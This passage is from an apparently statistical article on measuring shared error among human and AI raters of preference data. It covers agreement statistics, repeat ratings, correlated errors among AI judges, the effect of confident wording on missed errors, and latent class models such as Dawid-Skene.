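| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If the true value made up 0.15 of the variance and the shared error 0.30, the reliability column would not change, but the squared correlation for ten raters would fall to 0.30 and its ceiling to 0.33.

### Low agreement can hide shared error

Low agreement does not show that raters' errors are independent either. Suppose the true value accounts for 2% of the variance in ratings, shared error for 8% and individual noise for 90%. Two raters' ratings then correlate at only 0.10, but four-fifths of the variance they share is error. Averaging reduces the individual noise but not the shared error, so the average rating from 100 such raters has a reliability of 0.92 and a squared correlation with the true value of only 0.18.

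Raters who share errors can also show low overall agreement if they split into opposed groups. Suppose seven of ten raters always choose the longer response and three always choose the shorter, on items where the longer response is better half the time. Of the 45 pairs of raters, 24 always agree and 21 always disagree. Average agreement is 53% and kappa is about 0.07, close to what raters would get by flipping coins. The majority chooses the longer response every time, so its vote carries no information about which response is better. Comparing agreement within and between groups could expose the split, but only if someone knew each rater's group.

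### Two published kappas

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels for two datasets whose labels had previously been published only in combined form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two scores served as their preference. The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with each disagreement penalized in proportion to the square of its size.

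HelpSteer2's higher figure does not establish that it has better labels. The two datasets used different tasks, prompts, and raters, any of which could affect agreement. Even on identical tasks, the kappas would not show how much of the agreement reflects shared error.

A kappa weighted this way behaves much like an intraclass correlation, so it can stand in for *R*. Four raters would then have a reliability of 0.59 in MultiPref and 0.72 in HelpSteer2. Their effective number depends on how much of *R* is shared error:

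| Part of *R* that is shared error | Effective number of four raters, MultiPref | Effective number of four raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| All | 2.2 | 1.8 |

HelpSteer2 has the higher agreement but the lower worst case. Its raters have more in common, so if what they share is wrong, their ratings suffer more.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why annotators disagreed. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. They conclude that most disagreement reflects differing tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. That may be right, but a study of disagreements cannot find the mistakes that all annotators make, because those appear in the data as agreement.

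Response length can raise or lower agreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotators generally prefer longer responses, but add that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. In a later experiment reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants chose among four models' opening responses, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. This preference for length may be part of the true value if the target is what users like, but if the target is accuracy, much of it is probably shared error, which still raises kappa.

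HelpSteer2's original release left out samples with high disagreement. Such a filter raises the reported agreement. It also tends to remove samples where half the raters believed a false claim, while keeping samples where all of them did.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings, in which one person judges the same item again, help explain why raters disagree. So far *e*ᵢᵣ, the individual noise, has combined momentary lapses with a rater's lasting reaction to a particular item, such as a dislike of one response's tone. Suppose 0.20 of its 0.50 is lasting and 0.30 is momentary. Two ratings by the same person would then correlate at 0.70, compared with 0.45 for ratings by two different people. The 0.25 difference comes from the person's general tendency (0.05) and lasting reactions to individual items (0.20). Shared error, such as several raters believing the same fabricated citation,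 contributes to both correlations because each rater will probably make the same mistake again. Comparing the correlations therefore cannot reveal it.

Momentary noise in a rater's judgments can be large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, so 50% is not the chance level. The sample is small, but the pattern somewhat supports Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest preferences from its data.

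In other tasks, people's repeat ratings are more consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating fell within one point of the original. Correlations between different annotators were only 0.445 for meaning, 0.467 overall and 0.688 for form. Agreement within one point is a loose test on a five-point scale, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people.

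In a related check, *PRISM-X* had participants both rate and rank four models in the same session, after talking to them. Participants' top-rated and top-ranked models matched in 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. Of the same participants, 92.0% agreed that a statement they had written two years earlier still described how they wanted AI to behave. Agreeing with one's own words is an easy test, and nearly half edited the statement when offered the chance. Still, people may hold fairly stable general views while their judgments of particular responses vary.

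Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. This many repeats is enough to estimate momentary noise across a dataset, but not to rank individual raters precisely. If a rater is consistent on 68% of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 88%.

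### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets collected by other researchers. One was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. The search began with 136 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored similar content at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these pairs had identical responses, and 44 also came from the same model.

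The average gap in those 44 cases was 35 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the rater probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. These labels are interpretations of the content, since nobody interviewed the raters. The search kept only large gaps, so it cannot show how common inconsistency is. Some of the pairs may not be repeats over time, because after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated two responses sampled from the same model side by side, and the researchers do not describe excluding cases where the two were identical.

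The other dataset was *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in which the same 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

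The averages for two of these pairs help to separate individual noise from shared error:

| Equivalent pair | Gaps over 30 points | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Large gaps were about equally common in both pairs. They nearly cancelled out for the security prompts, as individual noise would. For the reactor prompts, the average moved by 15 points, which means many raters must have reacted to the wording in the same direction. If the two reactor requests are equally harmful, those raters shared an error. But one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and raters may reasonably have seen a difference.

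### How much of the 18.6% comes from the filter

Filtering the PluriHarms annotators for consistency caused the flips in 18.6% of majority harm labels mentioned earlier. The filter relies on variance because there were no repeat ratings to use. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes. For each annotator, the researchers compared the variance of ratings within a theme with a random baseline for that person, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. This method can misclassify annotators. Someone who gives every prompt in a theme the same score has no variance there and looks perfectly consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones may look erratic.

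To see how the filter affected majorities, the study repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts for panels from the more consistent half, and on 11 for panels from the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.7% appears to add these two comparisons (28 of 150). Removing the less consistent half alone changed the label on 11.3% of prompts.

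Some of those flips would have happened with any filter. On a closely divided prompt, a random half of 100 raters typically differs from the full group by about five percentage points, which is enough to change some majorities. If the share of raters calling a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the 150 prompts, a random half would flip about 6 of them. If the shares were all between 25% and 75%, it would flip about 12. The number for PluriHarms is probably in or near the range of 6 to 12, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. Chance alone could therefore explain the 11 flips from the inconsistent half. The 17 from the consistent half are probably more than chance would produce, but the study doesn't describe a comparison with random halves, which would settle it.

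The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, a gap too large to be due to chance. It may come partly from the scale. Ratings that average 90 out of 100 can have a variance of at most 900, compared with 2,500 for ratings that average 50. Dividing by each person's baseline removes some of this effect, but not necessarily all of it, because a person's ratings can still bunch near 100 in the themes they find most harmful. The filter may therefore have selected strict raters as well as reliable ones, and a stricter panel will call more borderline prompts harmful.

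A better test would compare the filter with many random halves and with halves chosen only for strictness. It would also measure consistency using true repeats, on prompts other than those used to count the flips. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

### What agreement statistics can establish

Agreement statistics are useful for checking a labelling process. A rater who clicks at random will agree with colleagues only at the chance level, which becomes obvious once they share enough items. Low agreement among careful raters can reveal unclear instructions or a hard task. In *PairPref*, for instance, two annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a remembered preference applied to a situation, but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations. This gap suggests that any revision of the task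 should start with how annotators choose acceptable replies.

Agreement also limits how accurate raters can be. If every item has one right answer, at least one rater is wrong in every disagreement. The two raters in the first table disagree on 30% of items, so their average error rate is at least 15%, no matter how their errors are related. For ratings on a scale, the squared correlation between the average rating and the truth cannot exceed the average rating's reliability, if individual noise is unrelated to the truth. In MultiPref, using kappa in place of *R* gives a limit of 0.59 for four raters.

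These limits do not apply when the target is a population's average preference, because a rater who disagrees may simply belong to the minority.

Agreement alone can put limits on accuracy, but estimating accuracy from it requires conditional independence. If the two raters in the table are equally accurate, do better than chance and make independent errors, each is wrong with probability *p*, and they disagree on a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of items. Setting this equal to 0.30 gives an error rate of 18%. If they share mistakes, as in the case where 20 of their 70 matching answers were wrong, the true error rate is 35%, but the estimate from agreement is still 18%.

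## Measuring shared error against a reference answer

An analyst can use a reference answer to find how many of two raters' matching labels are wrong, which agreement alone cannot show. The reference comes from outside the raters under study and can be an expert's verdict, a check against sources, or a test that runs the code in a response. After marking every label right or wrong against it, the analyst can calculate how much the raters' mistakes overlap.

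### From marked labels to an effective number

Write 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. For every pair of raters, correlate their marks across the items both of them judged. Then average the correlations over all pairs and use the result as ρ in the formula for the effective number of raters. (For marks with only two values, the ordinary Pearson correlation also goes by the name phi coefficient.)

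Suppose three raters judge ten items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rater is wrong on 30% of the items, so two raters with independent errors would both be wrong on 9%. A and B are both wrong on 20%, so their errors have a correlation of (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.524. C shares one mistake with A and one with B, each 10% of the items, which gives a correlation of 0.048 for each of those pairs. The average correlation across the three pairs is 0.206, so the effective number of raters is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.206), or 2.12.

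Counting the wrong raters on each item provides a check. The count is 3 on the first item, 2 on the second, 1 on the next four and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.89. For three independent raters with the same error rates, the variance would be 3 × 0.21, or 0.63. The design effect is the ratio of these variances, 1.41, and 3/1.41 again gives 2.12. This shortcut works when the raters have equal error rates.

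Ten items are far too few for real use, because a second shared mistake between A and C would have raised their correlation from 0.05 to 0.52. The effective number also leaves out how often raters are wrong, because a correlation subtracts each rater's average. Raters with a 1% error rate and raters with a 30% error rate can have the same effective number, so it means little without the error rates.

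### The largest eigenvalue and the participation ratio

Averaging the correlations treats all pairs alike. Two other measures use the whole correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of raters and has ones on its diagonal. The matrix's eigenvalues, λ, divide the raters' total variance, *n*, among separate patterns of error. If the raters' errors are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If they all make exactly the same mistakes, one eigenvalue is *n* and the rest are zero. The first measure divides the number of raters by the largest eigenvalue, and the second is the participation ratio:

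$$\frac{n}{\lambda_{\max}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}}$$

The bar over ρ² means the average of the squared correlations over all pairs. The correlation matrix for the three raters above has eigenvalues of 1.53, 0.99 and 0.48. The first measure therefore gives 1.96 and the participation ratio gives 2.53, compared with 2.12 from the average correlation.

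The gaps can be much wider. Here are three groups of ten raters:

| Error correlations | From the average correlation | From the largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every pair | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 among seven raters; the other three unrelated to anyone | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Two groups of five: 0.6 within each, −0.6 between them | 25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

When every pair has the same correlation, the first two measures are equal. Otherwise the eigenvalue measure is usually lower and never higher, because it uses the weighted combination of raters whose errors accumulate the most. In the second row, that combination is the block of seven. The participation ratio is higher than both in the first two rows because squaring shrinks moderate correlations (0.3 becomes 0.09).

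The third row could describe five raters who favour long answers and five who favour short ones. Their errors cancel, so their average is steadier than that of ten independent raters. But if each rater is wrong half the time, the average is steady only because about half the group is wrong on every item.

The measure based on the average correlation is the relevant one for a vote or an average with equal weights. A much lower eigenvalue figure suggests that a subgroup is making the same mistakes. The participation ratio counts distinct patterns of error and does not measure precision. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, illustrate this with two panels of four judges and four items on which people split evenly between two labels. Each panel consists of two pairs of judges. The members of a pair always give identical labels in the first panel and opposite labels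 in the second. Both panels have a participation ratio of 2, but the first is unanimous on two of the four items, while the second splits evenly on every item, as people do.

### Nine AI judges worth two votes

The largest demonstrations of these measures use AI judges, because having the same models label thousands of items costs little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. In its MNLI part, labellers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items and marked each judge's answers against the majority label of the 100 people.

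The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items. Correlations between pairs of judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Dividing nine by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, 4.17, gives almost the same figure, 2.16. At that average correlation, adding more judges would never bring the total above about 2.6 independent votes. The estimate stabilized at around 200 to 300 items, which is a useful guide for planning a human study, though a study may need more items if its raters' errors are less correlated or if the raters only partly overlap in the items they rate.

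All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority vote was right on about 94%. On the RewardBench benchmark, where the task is closer to preference labelling because judges choose the better of two responses, the same nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

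Labels such as "same provider" are not a reliable guide to which judges share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, used the same calculation and found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, with an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's panel, this gap was small, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Analysts of human data have the same reason to calculate correlations within and between recruitment channels instead of assuming that raters in a mixed group are independent.

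### Item difficulty

Errors can be correlated even if raters have nothing in common except the items. Some items are harder, so mistakes cluster on them. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a rater gets item *i* wrong, and suppose that raters err independently once the item is fixed. Two raters are then both wrong on item *i* with probability *p*ᵢ². Averaging this over items gives *p̄*² plus the variance of *p*ᵢ, where *p̄* is the mean error rate, so

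$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

The numerator is zero only if all items are equally hard, which is rare. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), for example, found that people rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas as more logical than slippery-slope arguments. Raters checking such arguments for fallacies would tend to miss the same ones.

Kohli tested how much of the judges' correlation came from item difficulty by sorting items into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them, then shuffling each judge's errors within each group. This kept the judges' error rates and the differences between groups but broke any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty measured this way explains little of it. Human disagreement is a coarse measure, though, because items that people find easy may still be hard for language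 models, and errors shared for that reason would look like a link between the judges in this test. Li and colleagues found that all 32 of their judges were wrong on 38 of 1,000 MNLI items, but they caution that this clustering of errors does not identify a specific source of shared error.

The error correlation should include the effect of item difficulty if the aim is to describe how mistakes are distributed across a dataset. But to find out whether particular raters share a misconception or copy each other, the analyst should compare them on items of similar difficulty.

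### The human comparison

Kohli also reports effective numbers for people: 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI (the same task with different sentences) and 4.03 on AlphaNLI (choosing the better of two explanations). These are roughly double the figures for the AI judges. Kohli suggests that the deficit is specific to language models, but the way the human figures were produced does not support that conclusion.

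Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the pooled answers of the 100 people. If 30 of the 100 were wrong on an item, each draw had a 30% chance of being wrong, regardless of the other nine. The draws are therefore independent given the item, and only variation in *p*ᵢ can correlate them. This means the human figures measure how unevenly disagreement was spread over items. They imply average correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16.

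Pooled answers don't show who gave them, so they reveal only the average correlation between people's errors. Suppose a crowd contains two equally large camps, each wrong on a different fifth of the items. Errors have a correlation of 1 within a camp and −0.25 between camps. The average is 0.375, which makes ten people equivalent to 2.3 independent votes. Ten people from the same camp, which recruiting through one channel might produce, would be equivalent to one vote.

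The comparison also favours people because the reference answer is the majority label of the same 100 people. On a task with two options, no more than half of them can be marked wrong on any item, and a false belief held by 80 of them is counted as correct. AI judges, however, can all be marked wrong on the same item. A fair comparison would need identified people who each labelled many of the same items, and a reference answer from someone else.

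### Different targets, different effective sizes

If the target is a population's vote share instead of a right answer, the error is the difference between the rater group's vote share and the population's, which can be positive or negative.

Li and colleagues measured the same 32 AI judges against both kinds of target. For the vote shares, they measured the squared distance between the judges' shares and those of the 100 people, then compared it with the distance expected for a few randomly chosen people. On MNLI, the expected squared distance is about 0.454 for one random person's label and 0.454/*m* for the shares of *m* people. The 32 judges' squared distance was 0.197, which makes them worth 0.454/0.197, or about 2.3 people. They also calculated a participation ratio from the judges' departures from the human shares and converted it into the number of random people whose departures would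 be equally varied.

| Effective size of 32 AI judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Distance from people's vote shares | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of departures from those shares | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The judges' answers are the same in every row, so someone who wanted to make the panel look good could report 6.5, and a critic could report 2. Part of the spread comes only from the choice of summary. On MNLI, the same matrix of right-or-wrong errors gives 1.97 from the average correlation and 3.54 from the participation ratio.

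The second row's method applies directly to human preference data. With two options, if *h* is the public's share for the first response, a rater pool's effective number is the average of *h*(1 − *h*) divided by the average squared gap between the pool's share and *h*. Suppose the public splits 62–38 on every item and a pool of 1,000 raters splits 50–50. The effective number is 0.236/0.0144, or about 16, so the pool estimates the public's preferences about as accurately as 16 randomly chosen members of the public would. This figure includes the pool's average difference from the public, which an error correlation would subtract.

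### Confident wording and missed errors

A confident tone is a well-studied source of shared error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked errors in 1,500 outputs and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

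The wording could also change how many errors a model really made, so the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves. They left out outputs in which the model refused to answer:

| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

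Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. If every error they marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the faulty authoritative outputs, compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. These figures combine several people's marks for each output, so most of the missed outputs were missed by more than one person. In another part of the study, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was a respectable 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected scale.

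The experiment has weaknesses. The 300 outputs were spread over five kinds of instruction, two of which concerned complexity, so each of the researchers' percentages probably comes from about 50 to 60 outputs. The researchers knew the hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the instructions changed more than tone.

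Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided that last problem by changing only individual words, such as "might" or "definitely". Each of 800 participants read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short text, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to include explanations with no planted error, since participants flagged only 15.5% of those but between 39% and 69% of each flawed kind, so some of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The effect is in the same direction as the earlier result but much smaller.

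Other studies from 2026 also found that people respond to signals of confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers at 3.77 on average when the answers were labelled high confidence and 3.62 when they were labelled low confidence. In the same analysis, correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62 respectively, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

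In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI partner's moves in a puzzle. They accepted 57.1% of wrong moves when given detailed descriptions of the moves, and 36.4% when the researchers added hedges. The researchers had used the correct answers to place these hedges on wrong moves, so it was sensible to trust the wording. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, which was unreliable, people accepted 50.2% of wrong moves. They also accepted only 60.1% of correct moves, compared with 78.6% with descriptions alone.

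None of these studies reports a correlation between individual raters' errors. Park and colleagues could not have calculated one, because each participant saw only one explanation.

### How a cue creates error correlation

The formula for item difficulty can turn a cue's effect into a correlation. Suppose each rater is normally wrong 20% of the time, but half the items contain a misleading cue that raises the error rate to 40%. Raters make their errors independently within each half. The mean error rate is 0.3. Two raters are both wrong on 4% of the ordinary items and 16% of the misleading ones, or 10% overall. If their errors were independent across the whole dataset, it would be 9%. The correlation is therefore

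$$\rho = \frac{0.10-0.09}{0.3\times0.7} = \frac{0.01}{0.21} = 0.048$$

Five raters are then equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.048), or 4.2, independent raters, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than 21. In preference data, the misleading half could be the items where the worse response is more confident. On the other items, a preference for confident responses would help raters choose correctly.

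The correlation grows with the square of the gap between the two error rates. With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.19 and the ceiling on the effective number of raters falls to about 5. The gap between hedged and confident wording in *Critical or Compliant?*, taken at face value, would give a correlation of about 0.01 and a ceiling near 100. Tone alone is therefore unlikely to explain a very low effective number, though length, formatting and plausible falsehoods could add to the correlation.

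If a known cue causes the correlation, the correlation should disappear when the analyst calculates it separately for items with and without the cue. Any correlation that remains has another cause. If raters respond to the cue in opposite ways, as they sometimes do with length, the cue produces negative correlations between their errors.

The ceiling of 21 applies to the average share of raters who are wrong, not to the accuracy of their majority vote. In this example, most raters get even the misleading items right. A majority of 101 raters would be wrong on about 1% of items, compared with 2.6% for 21 independent raters who are each wrong 30% of the time. Adding more raters would bring the majority's error rate close to zero. If the cue raised the raters' error rate to 60%, the majority would usually be wrong on the misleading half of the items, and adding more raters would make this more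 likely. A report on error correlation should therefore also give the number of items on which most raters were wrong.

### When the reference is wrong

References contain mistakes too, and these can push the measured correlation in either direction.

Suppose each rater is wrong on 20% of items, the raters' errors are uncorrelated, and the reference answer is wrong on 10% of items for unrelated reasons. Where the reference is wrong, most of the raters are counted as wrong together. This raises their apparent error rate to 26% and the apparent correlation between their errors to 0.17. The effective number of independent raters then appears to have a ceiling of about 6, when it would actually keep growing as raters were added.

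The opposite happens when the reference shares the raters' mistakes. Suppose every rater falls for the same trick on 10% of items and is wrong on 10% of the rest, independently. The true error correlation is 0.47, so ten raters are worth 1.9 independent ones. If the reference's writer fell for it too, the analyst marks the raters' wrong labels on those items as correct. The measured correlation then drops to 0.01, and the same ten raters seem to be worth 9.1.

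Li and colleagues show the first effect in real data. When they estimated people's vote shares on MNLI from 5 labels per item instead of 100, the effective size based on the variety of departures fell from 4.24 to a median of 3.35, because noise in the reference shifts every judge's error by the same amount. Weak support for the reference answer causes a similar problem. Of the 51 items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, 22 had a reference answer that fewer than half the people had chosen.

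The second effect is harder to catch because it makes the data look better. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four benchmarks in which people had labelled AI summaries as faithful or unfaithful to a source. A single unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but the human labels followed this rule less closely than they followed the average quality of the sentences, as judged one by one by five AI models. A manual review confirmed that a substantial fraction of the summaries labelled faithful contained real errors. If new raters also judged summaries by their average quality, checking them against these labels would count many of the mistakes they share as correct answers.

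People who write reference answers can agree with each other and still share a bias, just as raters can. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a study of automatic answer checkers, warns of a possible shared bias even though its two annotators agreed on all 200 answers they both marked. For AI judges, Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because models from the judges' own families had helped produce some of its reference answers.

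A reference is most useful when its author uses a method that is unlikely to repeat the raters' mistakes. Checking each sentence of a summary against its source is safer than asking an expert for an overall impression, and running a program is safer than reading it. Where no such method exists, analysts can calculate the correlation between raters' errors twice, using references made in different ways. If the results differ greatly, at least one reference is distorting them. Similar results are reassuring only if the two references are unlikely to share mistakes.

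## Inferring a common error factor from the labels alone

Most preference datasets come without reference answers. Statistical models for such data treat the right answer on each item as an unknown and estimate it together with the raters' error rates. The standard Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters' labels are independent given the right answer, so it gives wrong estimates when raters share errors. Later models relax that assumption and can recover a good deal about how raters differ. None of these models can separate the truth from an error that all raters share equally, because both have the same effect on the labels.

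### The Dawid-Skene model

Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, describe the Dawid-Skene model as the basis of most methods for learning from crowdsourced labels. In this model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each right answer. Let π*ₖ* be the share of items whose right answer is *k*, and θ*ₖₗ* a rater's probability of giving label *l* on those items. Preference labels allow only two answers, first response or second, so each rater has two error rates, one for each right answer.

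Nobody knows the right answers or the error rates at the start. A procedure called expectation-maximisation estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the right answer on each item, usually from the share of raters who chose each response.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate that rater's confusion matrix, and average the guesses to estimate π.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer on each item, with the formula below.
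4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{labels on item } i) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{r} \theta^{(r)}_{k,\,y_{ir}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the right answer on item *i*, *y*ᵢᵣ is rater *r*'s label, and the product is over everyone who labelled the item. A rater who usually agrees with the emerging consensus gets low error rates in step 2 and more weight in step 3. This works well if errors are independent. It gives little weight to people who click at random and can even use labels from a rater who is reliably wrong.

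The model needs at least three raters. Two raters produce a two-by-two table with three free proportions, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of items with each true answer. With three raters, there are seven free proportions and seven unknowns, which is enough to estimate everything but leaves no proportions to test whether the model is right.

### How shared errors pass for accuracy

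For three raters the estimates have an exact formula, so it is possible to see where they come from. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), Pepe and Janes derive it from the associations between the raters' labels, and warn that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails. The formula is simplest when each response is the better one half the time and a rater is equally accurate either way. Let *a* be a rater's accuracy, and let *g* be the share of items on which two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree. If errors are independent, *g* for raters A and B equals (2*a*_A − 1)(2*a*_B − 1). Combining the three pairs gives

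$$(2a_A-1)^2 = \frac{g_{AB}\;g_{AC}}{g_{BC}}$$

This formula estimates rater A's accuracy entirely from how often A agrees with the other raters, without using the correct answers. Anything that makes A and B agree more often therefore raises the estimates for both.

Suppose A and B are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while C is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors. A and B agree with each other on 79% of items and with C on only 66%. Putting those figures into the formula almost reverses the raters' accuracies:

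| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate | 88% | 88% | 71% |

On 23.5% of items, A and B agree but C disagrees. The fitted model gives A and B's answer a 96% chance of being right on those items, but that answer is right only 25% of the time. The model's weighted vote is correct on 78% of all items, while C alone is correct on 90%. No test of fit could reveal the problem, because the model's incorrect accuracy estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of labels.

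Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, collected cases in which researchers could check such estimates against the truth. (Latent class models are the wider family to which Dawid-Skene belongs. The latent class is the unobserved answer.) In one case, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions, and the registrar's records showed who had really received a D or an F:

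| Question | Graduates with a D or F who denied it, according to the model | According to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

About a quarter of the graduates with a bad grade denied it on the first question, and about a quarter denied it on the third. Presumably they were mostly the same people, whether they were hiding the grade or had forgotten it. Because their answers were consistent, the model counted most of them as graduates with no bad grades. In another case, the model estimated false-positive rates of 13%, 13% and 31% for three hearing tests, but the rates measured against a definitive test were 40%, 36% and 54%.

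Spencer explains the pattern with an argument that goes back to Uebersax. The model sorts items into two classes to account for the agreement between labels. Suppose that the labels are related to the truth only through those classes. Then some items whose right answer is "no" fall in the model's "no" class, where raters seldom say "yes", and others fall in its "yes" class, where raters often do. The true error rate on these items is an average over both groups, so it cannot be lower than the rate in the first group, which is the model's estimate. Rater C in the example above is an exception because C tracks the truth better than the model's classes do, so the model overstates C's error rate.

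### Letting items differ in difficulty

One way to repair the model is to let some items be harder than others for everyone. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, describe two versions that epidemiologists use to assess tests for a disease without a definitive test. The first adds a random effect *u*ᵢ, an unobserved number for each item that shifts every rater's answer in the same direction:

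$$P(y_{ir}=1 \mid z_i=k,\, u_i) = \Phi(\beta_{rk} + \sigma_k u_i)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β sets the rater's usual tendency, and σₖ sets how strongly items vary. When σₖ is zero, the model reduces to conditional independence. The second version, a finite mixture, assumes that raters always get some items right and can make mistakes only on the rest.

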